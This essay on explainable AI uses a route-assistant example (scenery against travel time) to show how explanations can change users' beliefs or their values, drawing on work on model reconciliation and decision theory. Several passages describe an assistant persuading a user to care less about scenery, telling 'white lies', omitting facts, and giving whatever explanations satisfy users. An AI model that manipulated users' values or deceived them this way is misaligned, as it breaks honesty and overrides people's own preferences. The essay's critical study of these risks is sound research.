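# When AI explanations change what people want

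## Two ways to settle a disagreement between a user and an AI system

AI systems that recommend a course of action often give reasons for it. A navigation app may show that one road is quicker but has a toll, and a chatbot that advises someone to turn down a job will usually explain why. Researchers in explainable AI study these reasons, usually to help people understand and check a system's decisions. But an explanation also influences the person who receives it. When the user wanted something other than what the system recommended, an explanation can settle the disagreement in two ways. It may change the user's mind, or it may show the user that the system has been pursuing the wrong goal, in which case someone should change the system.

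### A choice between two roads

Maya is planning a drive and asks a route assistant for directions. She expects it to recommend the coast road, which takes 60 minutes and has 30 points for scenery on the assistant's map. Instead, it recommends the motorway, which takes 40 minutes and has 5 points. A landslip may have blocked part of the coast road, and the diversion would add 40 minutes. Maya thinks the chance that the road is blocked is 10%.

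How much extra driving is a better view worth? Maya would accept one more minute at the wheel for each extra point of scenery. The assistant's objective, meaning the quantity that its developers built or trained it to maximise, allows only 0.2 minutes, or twelve seconds. Write w for this weight on scenery, in minutes per point, and p for the chance of a landslip. The coast road offers 25 more points than the motorway, takes 20 more minutes, and carries an expected delay of 40p minutes. Its advantage over the motorway, counted in minutes, is therefore

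25w − 20 − 40p

A positive result favours the coast road. For Maya, with w = 1 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 25 − 20 − 4 = +1. For the assistant, with w = 0.2 and the same p, it gives 5 − 20 − 4 = −19.

The entire 20-minute gap comes from the weight on scenery, since both sides use the same travel times, scenery points and value of p (10%). The landslip does not decide the assistant's ranking. With p at zero its result is still −15, so it would recommend the motorway even if the coast road were certain to be open. Maya's preference is much easier to change. She switches to the motorway if p rises above 12.5% or if her weight on scenery drops below 0.96.

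A weight that is wrong for Maya need not be a blunder, because it may have been fitted to other drivers' trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, describes fitting road scores, region by region, to trips that people had actually made, on the reasoning that each trip reveals how the traveller traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety, scenery and other things. The global model's top route matched the driver's route exactly in about 50% of trips, compared with 43% for a hand-designed rule. In the other half, drivers went a different way, whether because they wanted something different or because they believed something different about the roads. A weight of 0.2 could therefore be a fair summary of the drivers around Maya even if it describes her poorly.

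### Three ways to reach agreement

Suppose that before Maya leaves, the assistant receives an engineer's report and tells her what it says: the slope above the coast road has begun to move, and the chance of a blockage is now 50%. Maya values scenery as much as she did before, but her sum becomes 25 − 20 − 20 = −15, so she takes the motorway. She would have done the same if she had read the report herself.

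The assistant could also say nothing about the landslip and try to lower her weight instead. It might tell her that serious people do not drive an extra twenty minutes for a view. If this lowers her weight below 0.96, she switches, though she has learned nothing new about either road. If it lowers her weight to 0.2, she reaches the assistant's own figure of −19.

The other way is to change the assistant. Maya objects that a scenery point is worth a minute to her, and she or the developer raises the assistant's scenery weight from 0.2 to 1. The formula now returns +1 for both Maya and the assistant, and the assistant recommends the coast road.

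| What changes | Maya's result | Assistant's result | Recommended and preferred road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | +1 | −19 | They disagree |
| Both learn that a landslip is 50% likely | −15 | −35 | Motorway |
| Maya's weight on scenery falls to 0.2 | −19 | −19 | Motorway |
| The assistant's weight on scenery rises to 1 | +1 | +1 | Coast road |

After the engineer's report, the two results still differ by 20 minutes. Maya and the assistant agree about the road but not about how much scenery is worth, so the dispute will return as soon as someone clears the slope.

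Someone who sees only that Maya took the motorway cannot tell whether she did so because of the report or because of the talk about serious people. Her later choices might help. On a day when the coast road is certainly open, Maya gets +5 and drives along the coast if she kept her old weight, but gets −15 and stays on the motorway if her weight fell to 0.2. This test misses small shifts. With a weight of 0.9, she would take the motorway at a 10% risk of landslip and the coast road at no risk, just as she would if her weight had stayed at 1 and the report had changed her mind.

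Both causes can also contribute to the same switch. Suppose one message raises her estimate of the landslip from 10% to 11% and lowers her weight from 1 to 0.97. Neither change would be enough alone, but together they bring her result to −0.15, so she switches. If asked why, she would probably mention the landslip.

Correcting the assistant has its own difficulties. Zhe, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents*, built a route planner that sets its weights from the user's own words. A language model gives each feature, such as scenery or safety, a 0 if the user did not mention it, 0.5 for a moderate preference and 1 for a strong requirement. On a simulated map, a request for more scenery cut the route's scenic cost (where lower is better) from 9.42 to 4.22, while tolls rose from 1.70 to 7.25 and the distance hardly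 changed. So the system can adjust to the user, and the trade-off is visible. But it gives scenery no weight if the user did not think to mention it, and it falls back on distance alone when the user states no preferences. The language model also misinterprets requests, so Maya could tell such a planner what she wants and still end up with the wrong weight. On 100 test requests, it scored 0.79 out of 1 for identifying preferences, on a measure that penalises both missed preferences and invented ones.

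### Mental models and the direction of reconciliation

Maya reasons from her mental model, which is her picture of the task (the roads and their risks) and of the system (what she thinks the assistant can do and what she thinks it is for). *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of work on planning software, attributes the need for explanations largely to users' mental models. Users have preconceptions about a system, and they judge even its best plan by their own version of the problem, which the system can only estimate.

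Maya's beliefs about the assistant's goal can matter as much as her beliefs about the coast. Suppose she assumes that the assistant weighs scenery as she does. With a weight of 1, the formula favours the motorway only when the risk of a landslip exceeds 12.5%, so she could reasonably conclude from the recommendation that the assistant has bad news about the slope. It, in fact, has no such news, and she would give up the coast road because she was mistaken about the assistant's goal, before it had given any reasons.

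An explanation tells the user why a system recommends something, and it works by changing the user's mental model. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a work on planning software, explanations become necessary when the system's best plan is not also the best plan from the person's point of view. The system then has several true things it could mention. It could tell Maya that the coast road may be blocked, which would push her towards the motorway. It could also tell her that it counts a scenery point as twelve seconds of driving, which is the reason for the recommendation. If she knew this, she would probably ignore the advice or go looking for the setting.

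Drivers already receive similar explanations. In the Google Maps announcement *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Daniel (2026) said the app would tell drivers about the trade-offs between alternate routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll, and would alert them to crashes and road works. A message about trade-offs helps a driver compare two routes, but it does not reveal how much weight the app gave to tolls versus travel time when it ranked them.

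The direction of reconciliation is whether the user or the system changes to end a disagreement. The word "reconciliation" comes from researchers at Arizona State University, who treat an explanation as a change to the user's model that makes the system's decision look best in that model too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) says that a system whose plan puzzles the person it works with can either change its behaviour to suit the person's model or move that model closer to its own.

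Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, illustrated the choice with a search-and-rescue robot. A commander who is not at the scene expects the robot to take the shortest path on their shared map, but the robot finds debris blocking that path. It can clear the debris and go the expected way, which is difficult and sometimes impossible, or take another path and tell the commander about the blockage. Going the expected way is called explicable behaviour, which a system chooses because it fits what the user already expects.

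Neither course changes the robot's own map or goals. That is appropriate in the rescue, because the robot is at the scene and is right about the debris. The landslip on Maya's coast road is a similar case, but the weight on scenery is not. An assistant could recommend the coast road only because Maya expects it to, but with its weight still at 0.2, the motorway would return to the top whenever it went back to ranking by its own objective. To settle the dispute in her favour for good, someone has to correct the weight. Chakraborti and colleagues briefly allow for this when they remark that the person who receives an explanation may use it to update her own model or negotiate, for instance over a change to the robot's model.

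An explanation also doesn't have to be true to sway the user. Kambhampati pointed out that the same technique would let a personal assistant tell its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) also worried about people who do not notice that an apparently simple tool is building a model of them, and thought that people would be much more guarded with social media platforms if they realised the platforms were profiling them.

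### Choices with no agreed right answer

Maya can check the landslip with the highway authority, but she has nobody to ask whether a scenery point is worth a minute, because no fact about the road settles it. Many of the questions people now ask AI systems, such as whether to leave a job or whether a manager's criticism was unfair, are more like the scenery question than the landslip one.

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, measured how people put such questions to chatbots. Fifty-two people in the United States let the researchers' software label 140,834 messages they had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The software separated requests that hand over the judgement ("What should my fitness goals be?") from requests for help in reaching one, such as asking for some ways to identify fitness goals. The share of requests that handed over the judgement grew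 over the period (its correlation with time was 0.80), while requests for options became rarer. The researchers had recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone. But conversational AI now has more than a billion monthly users, so even a habit limited to some of them would involve a great many decisions.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the kind of request they made most often. When the researchers asked how an AI system should respond to personal questions, 6 leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

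Agreement is hard to interpret in such cases. Cheng and colleagues note that most research on reliance, meaning how often people follow a system's advice, has used tasks with a verifiable answer. In those tasks, researchers can measure overreliance by counting how often people follow wrong advice. When someone asks whether to quit a job and then quits as advised, researchers have no correct answer to check the advice against.

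People seem to like the advice. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reported on a British poll that the Social Market Foundation released in October 2026. More than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. That measures satisfaction, and Maya might be satisfied too if the assistant had talked her out of caring about scenery.

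Companies that run chatbots can see much more of what happens than pollsters can, but not everything. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The researchers could identify the topics and grade how readily Claude had flattered people. They could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would otherwise have asked, so they proposed interviewing people after they had received guidance.

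## Explanation as a change to the user's model

Chat transcripts rarely show what someone believed or wanted before asking for advice. Planning software, which works out sequences of actions for robots and other machines, is easier to study because researchers can write down both the system's model of the task and the user's. Chakraborti and colleagues used two such models to define what an explanation has to change.

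### The model reconciliation problem

A planning model lists what is true at the start, the goal, and the available actions, with each action's preconditions, effects and cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost.

Call the system's model S. Call the user's model of the system U: what she thinks the system knows, what she thinks it can do and what she thinks it is trying to achieve. Write C(π, S) for the cost of a plan π in model S, and C\*(S) for the cost of the cheapest plan in S. The user has reason to be puzzled when

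C(π, S) = C\*(S), but C(π, U) > C\*(U)

The system has chosen its best plan, π, but the user can think of one that is better according to her own model, U. An explanation is a set of changes to U. It is complete if the changes produce a new model, U′, in which C(π, U′) = C\*(U′), so that she can no longer think of a better plan. Each change must make her model agree with the system's model, S, on some point, and S itself never changes.

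Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will see the tuck as a wasted step. Adding one fact to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in that model too.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

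The researchers looked for the shortest complete explanation, which they call "minimally complete", because a list of every difference between the two models could be long and hard to take in.

Suppose Maya has a ferry to catch and, for once, cares only about time. So does the route assistant. She thinks the motorway takes 40 minutes, the coast road 60 and a third route, the valley road, 75, because she believes that a bridge on it is closed. The assistant recommends the valley road. Its model contains four facts that hers lacks:

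- Roadworks add 30 minutes to the motorway.
- A landslip adds 40 minutes to the coast road.
- The valley bridge has reopened, which saves 20 minutes.
- Temporary traffic lights add 8 minutes to the valley road.

With all four facts, the motorway takes 70 minutes, the coast road 100 and the valley road 63. The search first checks whether the valley road is already the fastest in Maya's model. It isn't, so the search adds each fact alone, and then pairs of facts, until it finds a model in which the valley road is the fastest.

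| Facts added to Maya's model | Motorway | Coast road | Valley road | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 75 | Motorway |
| Roadworks | 70 | 60 | 75 | Coast road |
| Landslip | 40 | 100 | 75 | Motorway |
| Bridge | 40 | 60 | 55 | Motorway |
| Traffic lights | 40 | 60 | 83 | Motorway |
| Roadworks and landslip | 70 | 100 | 75 | Motorway |
| Roadworks and bridge | 70 | 60 | 55 | Valley road |

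The search can stop here because no single fact was enough, so there is no shorter explanation. The assistant tells Maya that there are roadworks on the motorway and that the bridge is open again. The other four pairs would all have failed.

The number of possible models doubles with each added difference, from 16 with four differences to 1,024 with ten. To save time, the algorithm first tries changes that concern either the recommended plan or the plan the user currently expects. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests, the search still took between 48 seconds and almost two hours on four block-stacking puzzles with ten differences between the models. The explanations could be very short, though, needing only one or two of the ten differences on problems involving a simulated rover.

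People seem to explain plans in a similar way. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a study in which participants had to justify a route to a teammate who had a different map. When asked to give as little information as possible, most participants gave minimally complete explanations.

A short explanation may fail when the user learns more. If Maya later hears about the traffic lights, her estimate for the valley road rises to 63 minutes, while she still thinks the coast road takes 60. She might switch to the coast road and run into the landslip. If the assistant had also mentioned the landslip, no later fact from its model could have overturned the explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues call this longer version, which here has three facts instead of two, a minimally monotonic explanation.

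The method also depends on knowing what Maya believes. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she has heard about the roadworks, it will mention only the bridge, and she will take the motorway. The 2017 paper assumed that the system has the user's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this assumption as unrealistic for robots that assist people, since users would have to spell out everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's model differs from the robot's. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which concerns tasks that pass between people and AI systems, uses no model of the recipient, because nobody could verify one. Its software instead reconciles reports about the state of the task.

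### Explicable behaviour and its price

The assistant could recommend the motorway, as Maya expects, without explaining anything. This would be explicable behaviour, but the motorway actually takes 70 minutes, seven more than the valley road.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes an algorithm that weighs the two options against each other. It looks for a plan π and an explanation E that minimise

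|E| + α × [C(π, S) − C\*(S)]

on the condition that π is optimal in the user's updated model. Here |E| is the number of changes in the explanation, and the bracket is the extra cost of choosing π over the system's best plan. The constant α says how many changes to the user's model the system would make to save one unit of cost.

On the ferry trip, recommending the motorway in silence scores 7α, and recommending the valley road with two facts scores 2. The assistant therefore explains itself if α is above 2/7, that is, when it counts each fact as less of a burden than 3.5 minutes of driving. If α equals the total number of differences between the models, the algorithm always finds the system's best plan and the shortest explanation for it. With α at 4, silence on the ferry trip would score 28, while the explained recommendation would still score 2. The formula does not include the effort Maya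 spends understanding what the assistant tells her.

Sreedharan and colleagues give a more general formula, with separate weights for the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating and the cost of leaving the user puzzled. A system that uses it may choose to leave the user partly puzzled. In their rescue example, if each message costs 50, the robot's best option is to clear a rubble-filled passage and follow a route close to the one its commander expects, without explaining anything.

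The extra cost in the bracket is measured by the system's own objective. This made no difference on the ferry trip, where Maya and the assistant had the same goal of saving time. It matters on her scenic drive, where the coast road is 19 minutes worse than the motorway by the assistant's objective but one minute better by hers. If the assistant recommends the coast road because she expects it, the formula gives a score of 19α. If it recommends the motorway and tells her how much weight it gives scenery, the score is 1, counting that weight as a single entry in the model.

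With α at 0.05, the coast road scores 0.95, and Maya gets the recommendation she expected. But on a drive where all the times and scenery points are twice as large, the coast road scores 1.9, so the assistant goes back to recommending the motorway and explaining why. Maya would still prefer the coast road, now by two minutes. Her expectations changed the recommendation for the first drive, but the weight stayed at 0.2.

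Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, treat explicable behaviour and explanation as two ways to help an observer work out what a system intends. They tested a related behaviour, in which a simulated agent acts to reveal its goal. The agent walked through tunnels of coloured cells and earned rewards for stepping on one colour. That colour stayed the same, but as the researchers put more weight on making the goal recognisable, the agent's score for recognisability rose from 0.30 to 0.51 and its rate of getting through the tunnels fell from 99% to 87%.

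### The assumption that the system is right

In the ferry example, the assistant's four facts were true, as the theory assumes. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) write in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* that work on model reconciliation typically treats the system's model as the correct description of the task. Any user belief that contradicts the model therefore counts as false from the system's point of view. They consider this reasonable because the explanation comes from the system, which has only its own model to use.

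A robot inside a damaged building usually has a more accurate model than a commander with an old map. But the search works the same way when the system is wrong. Suppose the valley bridge is still closed and the assistant's traffic data are out of date. The assistant gives Maya the same two-fact explanation, so she takes the valley road. The trip takes 83 minutes, 13 more than on the motorway. The explanation has replaced her correct belief about the bridge with a false one. Requiring every change to match the system's model keeps its explanations sincere, but doesn't ensure that the model is accurate.

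Giving a reason at least exposes the mistake. If the assistant had only told Maya to take the valley road, she would have had little to argue with. When it adds that the bridge is open, she can answer that she saw the barriers this morning. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) notes that an explanation may lead to an error report if the robot's model turns out to be wrong. But the formal problem doesn't cover such reports, because its search changes only the user's model. When Vasileiou and colleagues extended the framework to uncertain models, they made the system's model of the user uncertain but still treated the knowledge the system explains from as certain.

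### When the difference lies in a goal or a weight

Before searching, Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm turns each model into a list of entries. One entry might record that the bridge is open at the start, another that the goal includes reaching the ferry, and another that some action costs 60. Goals and costs are in the same list as facts, and the search edits them in the same way.

Strictly, this is harmless. U is the user's model *of the system*, so a change to a goal or weight in it is a claim about the system's priorities, not about what the user should want. In the scenic drive example, once Maya knows how much weight the assistant gives to scenery, she can see why it ranks the motorway first. The explanation is then complete, and she is still free to take the coast road. Completeness here guarantees only that she could have predicted the recommendation.

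Sreedharan and colleagues use one symbol for the model a person uses to plan her own actions and another for her model of the robot. When the dispute is about facts, the distinction rarely matters in practice. If Maya learns that the assistant has the bridge listed as open, she will normally conclude that the bridge is open. But if she learns that the assistant gives scenery little weight, she has no similar reason to conclude that scenery is worth little.

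The two meanings are hard to separate in decision support, where software gives advice and a person acts on it. In work by Sreedharan and colleagues, the system compares a model it treats as true with the person's own model of the task, and its explanation supplies what the person's model lacks. Their example, RADAR, helps a fire commander make plans. It points out that the commander must alert the fire chief before sending out large engines and before sending out rescuers, and the commander can reject either correction. Both corrections concern procedure, but a person's model of a task also contains her goals and costs, and a change to those means "you should want this".

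The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines the mental model broadly, as whatever version of the decision problem the system believes the user to be working with. That could be Maya's idea of what the assistant is trying to do or of what she herself is trying to do, and a definition that covers both makes the difference easy to miss.

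A route assistant is a form of decision support, since Maya does the driving. In the scenic drive example, there is a moment when the engineer's report has reached the assistant but not her. If the search runs on her own model of the trip at that moment, it finds two differences from the assistant's model, the landslip risk and the weight on scenery. Changing either to the assistant's figure makes the motorway her best choice.

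Both explanations are complete, and each consists of one change. The 2017 algorithm treats all changes as equally important and chooses at random between equally good candidates, so it would be as likely to try to change how much Maya cares about the view as to tell her about the landslip. If the factual explanation had needed two facts instead of one, the algorithm would always have tried to change how much she cares about the view, because that explanation would have been shorter.

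Nobody appears to have intended this. Chakraborti and colleagues created differences in their experiments only by deleting preconditions and effects of actions from the human's model, so they never tested a disagreement about goals. They point out that developers can penalize some changes more than others without altering the algorithm. A developer could penalize changes to the user's goals heavily enough to prevent them, or remove them from the list of possible changes. But someone has to decide to do this, and must first know which entries are facts about the road and which are the user's preferences.

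### Omissions and white lies

After the two-fact explanation on the ferry trip, Maya still wrongly believed that the coast road would take 60 minutes, only five more than her new estimate for the valley road. If she had chosen the coast road for the sea air, thinking it would add only five minutes, she would have arrived 37 minutes later than by the valley road. A complete explanation guarantees that the recommended plan looks best, but it may mislead the user about how much better that plan is.

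Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out of explanations, noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. Sreedharan and colleagues are more uneasy. They concede that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, because such explanations may rely on the user's false beliefs to stay short, but they keep the word "lie" for statements the system knows to be false.

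A developer can produce such lies just by dropping the rule that every change must match the system's model. The assistant could then replace its two true facts with one false claim, that the valley road takes 35 minutes. The search would have far more changes to consider, so Sreedharan and colleagues remark that telling the truth may be computationally easier. Untrue explanations can also arise unintentionally. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues warn about systems that learn from feedback which explanations work, without representing the user's beliefs at all. Such systems may end up giving whatever explanations users find satisfying.

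*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) reports a survey with questions about whether people would accept an AI system that lied to them for a good cause. The 147 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They imagined two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. Of these participants, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and 48 imagined misleading a robot.

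Each group considered three kinds of manipulation. In the first, one teammate falsely reports that an area is clear so the other will search elsewhere. In the second, a teammate takes a roundabout route because of rubble in several places, but falsely says the reason is a single blocked door. In the third, a teammate without a key blocks the other's path so the other has to come and open a locked door. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each manipulation was fine, then rated it again assuming the misled teammate would later find out.

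Opinion was split for and against in all three groups. The answers were almost the same whether a person or a robot misled a human. People were more willing to mislead a robot, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of the white lie about the door. When participants learned that the teammate would find out about the lie, approval fell except among those with a robot teammate.

Participants also judged an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, and support was even higher in the two groups with robots. So although participants disagreed about false explanations, they were fairly tolerant of true ones that were not the real reason. But such explanations are of little use to anyone trying to find out what a system is optimising.

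This was a thought experiment, and its wording favoured the manipulation. Participants read that the untruth would improve the team's performance or explain the plan more effectively, but a real system would have to estimate these benefits and might be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that people would forgive a robot's honest mistake more easily than a lie that backfired.

The scenarios also gave both teammates the same goal. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that deception for the greater good can occur even when a team's goals are precisely defined, and they treat conflicts of values as a separate problem. They note that commercial devices are likely to have a built-in tendency to maximise the maker's profits, which may conflict with what the customer expects. In the scenic drive example, a lie that sent Maya down the motorway would gain 19 minutes by the assistant's objective but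 lose one minute by hers.

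## What an explanation can change: beliefs, preferences and values

A developer who wants to stop an assistant from changing users' goals has to distinguish those goals from users' beliefs. Decision theorists and philosophers have made this distinction in several ways, and some doubt that it can be made cleanly.

### Beliefs, instrumental preferences and final values

Someone who has to choose between two lottery tickets may not care which she gets. If she then learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, she will prefer it, although she still wants the same thing as before, to win. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, use this example to separate preferences derived from information from the more fundamental preferences underneath. One can find the fundamental ones by repeatedly asking the person to justify her choice until she can only answer that she likes one thing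 more than another.

An explanation could therefore change a belief, such as Maya's estimate that there is a 10% chance of a landslip. That could in turn change an instrumental preference, which is a preference for an option based on beliefs about what it will lead to, such as her preference for the coast road. An explanation could also change a final value, which is something she wants for its own sake. In the route example, this is scenery, and her weight w measures how much time she would give up for it.

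Expected utility theory keeps these apart. In the version that Leonard Savage published in 1954, a person gives each possible consequence a utility and each state of the world a probability, then chooses the act with the highest average utility. For Maya, the utility of a drive in minutes is its scenery points times w, minus the travel time. With w at 1, the consequences are:

| | Coast road open | Coast road blocked |
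|---|---|---|
| Maya takes the coast road | −30 | −70 |
| Maya takes the motorway | −35 | −35 |

At a 10% risk of a landslip, the coast road averages 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−70) = −34, which is better than the motorway's −35. At a 20% risk it averages −38, so she takes the motorway. The numbers in the table are the same, so her choice has reversed without any change in her final values.

The same thing happens outside toy examples. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier finding that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

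### Dividing a changed choice between belief and value

Suppose one message from the assistant raises Maya's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers her weight on scenery from 1 to 0.9. The coast road's advantage, 25w − 20 − 40p, drops from +1 minute to 22.5 − 20 − 8 = −5.5 minutes. The change in belief accounts for 40 × 0.1 = 4 minutes of this 6.5-minute drop, and the change in value accounts for the other 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 minutes.

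| | w = 1 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | +1 | −1.5 |
| p = 0.2 | −3 | −5.5 |

The split measures how far each change moved her towards the motorway. It can't identify one of them as the cause of the switch, because either change alone would have made her switch.

A small change in her values would have been enough to reverse her choice. With p still at 0.1, the choice reverses once w drops below 0.96, so an assistant would only have to make her care 5% less about scenery.

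The split is this neat because the formula adds the effect of w to the effect of p. If the diversion also ran inland and took 20 points off the scenery, w and p would interact, since a landslip would matter more to someone who cared more about the view. The advantage would then fall by 8.1 minutes. The change in belief would account for 6 of those minutes if it came first, but only 5.8 if it came second.

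A larger difficulty is that the weight may depend on a belief. Maya might like sea views only because she thinks they leave her less tired. If so, scenery isn't a final value for her, and evidence that views make no difference to tiredness would lower w by correcting a mistake. The 2.5 minutes would then also count as a change in belief. Whether a change in w counts this way depends on why Maya wants scenery, which the formula leaves out.

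### Direction of fit

One reason it matters which of the two numbers moved comes from *Intention* (1957), in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared two lists. A shopper carries a list of things to buy, while a detective follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the basket. When list and basket differ, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, 1998). Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

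Maya's 10% is like the detective's list. If the slope is moving, her figure is wrong and she should change it. The weight she gives scenery is more like the shopper's list, because a dull drive gives her a reason to pick another road next time, but not to care less about views. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) describe how followers of David Hume use this difference. A belief can be criticized for not fitting the world, but a desire for something the world doesn't contain hasn't failed in that way.

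Some philosophers reply that to desire something is to believe it would be good. On this view, an explanation that lowers the weight Maya gives scenery has changed her mind about how good scenery is, so all 6.5 minutes come from a change in belief.

David Lewis tried to refute this view in "Desire as Belief" (1988). Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the argument. Let A be the proposition that Maya takes the coast road, and A° the proposition that her taking it would be good. If desires are beliefs, the strength of her desire for A equals P(A°), the probability she gives to A°. Lewis added a premise: learning that A is true should not change how much she desires it. Together, these require that

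P(A° given A) = P(A°)

Ordinary learning can break this equation. Suppose Maya gives A and A° a probability of one half each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of one quarter. She then learns that A and A° are not both true. The three remaining combinations each have a probability of one third, so P(A°) is one third, but P(A° given A) is zero. Her desire for the coast road would vanish as soon as she learned that she was going to take it, which Lewis's premise forbids.

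Lewis's critics mostly attack the premise. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that the premise is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis used. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, recommends a different thesis, that a rational person desires things according to how good she expects them to be. This thesis is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks both sides should accept it.

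The dispute is still open, but the route example can work whichever side is right. Bradley and List divide each possible world into a factual part, such as the state of the roads, and an evaluative part, which determines what is good. If a person treats the two as independent, learning a fact doesn't change her evaluative beliefs. Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs can then still separate the 4 minutes from the 2.5, treating the first as a matter of factual belief and the second as a matter of evaluative belief.

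That separation weakens when the two parts are correlated. Bradley and List imagine decathletes who are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, and who therefore prefer a standard of athleticism that favours jumping. If they learned they would sprint well, they might prefer one that favours sprinting. Similarly, if Maya is told that she will probably end up on the motorway, she might decide that sea views are overrated. A purely factual message would then have changed both p and w.

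### Reminders and redescriptions

Sometimes an explanation changes a person's choice by changing what she is thinking about. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), Dietrich and List derive a person's preferences from the properties she has in mind (the "motivationally salient" ones) and a stable ranking of combinations of properties (her "weighing relation"). In their example, a person who is thinking only about sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. If health also comes to mind, she prefers the healthy one, because her weighing relation, which hasn't changed, puts health above sweetness.

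Suppose Maya's son is coming along, and he gets carsick on winding roads. She knows this but hasn't thought of it today. The assistant reminds her, and she would drive two minutes longer to spare him. The coast road's advantage falls from +1 to −1, although p and w haven't changed and she has learned nothing new. On Dietrich and List's account, her values haven't changed either, because the reminder made her consider a concern she already had.

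New information may not explain every change in what people want. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices and incomes could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, with preferences staying stable. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that such explanations can cover everything. They point out that appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones, and that adults lose the tastes they had as children. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, also object that standard theory leaves out changes that come from experience.

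Their 2010 paper adds more formal objections. In the standard theory, a learner must already have assigned some probability to whatever she later discovers, so she can't have been unaware of it. Learning also tends to be permanent, whereas attention comes and goes. And a person whose preferences changed only through information would have no reason to guard against her future self. But a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside.

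A choice made after a reminder is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a choice made after learning a fact, because attention comes and goes. An advertisement could turn the person's attention back to sweetness and away from health. In the cake example, the best check is to see what the person chooses while thinking about both. Maya's case is harder because she cares about many more than two things, and a reminder about bends might matter less to her after one about the beach halfway along.

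Redescriptions are more troublesome. The assistant might call the coast road "wasteful". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses concepts like this, which philosophers call thick because they combine description with evaluation. Maya already knew that the road takes longer, but if she accepts the word "wasteful", she also accepts that the extra time isn't worth spending, which is the point in dispute.

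Dietrich and List allow two answers to whether Maya's values have changed. Her preference between the roads may have changed, or she may have stable preferences between options as she perceives them and now perceives the coast road as a different option. They leave the choice between these accounts to psychology. The second is risky as a standard for AI systems because a developer could use it to argue that almost any persuasion leaves the user's values unchanged. It is safer to break the description into parts and ask which of them Maya could check.

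### Preferences that people construct when asked

Splitting the 6.5 minutes also required assuming that Maya had a weight of 1 before the assistant spoke. A long line of research, much of it by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, suggests that people often form their preferences on the spot. In their review of the evidence, Kanwal and Tran report that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, even though the underlying probabilities are identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for their preferences already influences them.

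Suppose the assistant asks Maya how many extra minutes she would drive for 25 more points of scenery. She says 25, which gives a weight of 1. If it had asked how many extra points would make up for 20 more minutes, she might have said 22, which gives a weight of about 0.91. Both questions measure the same quantity, but at a 10% risk of a landslip, the coast road is the better choice with the first weight and the motorway with the second. If her weight later fell from 1 to 0.9, nobody could tell whether her values had changed or she had just been asked in a different way.

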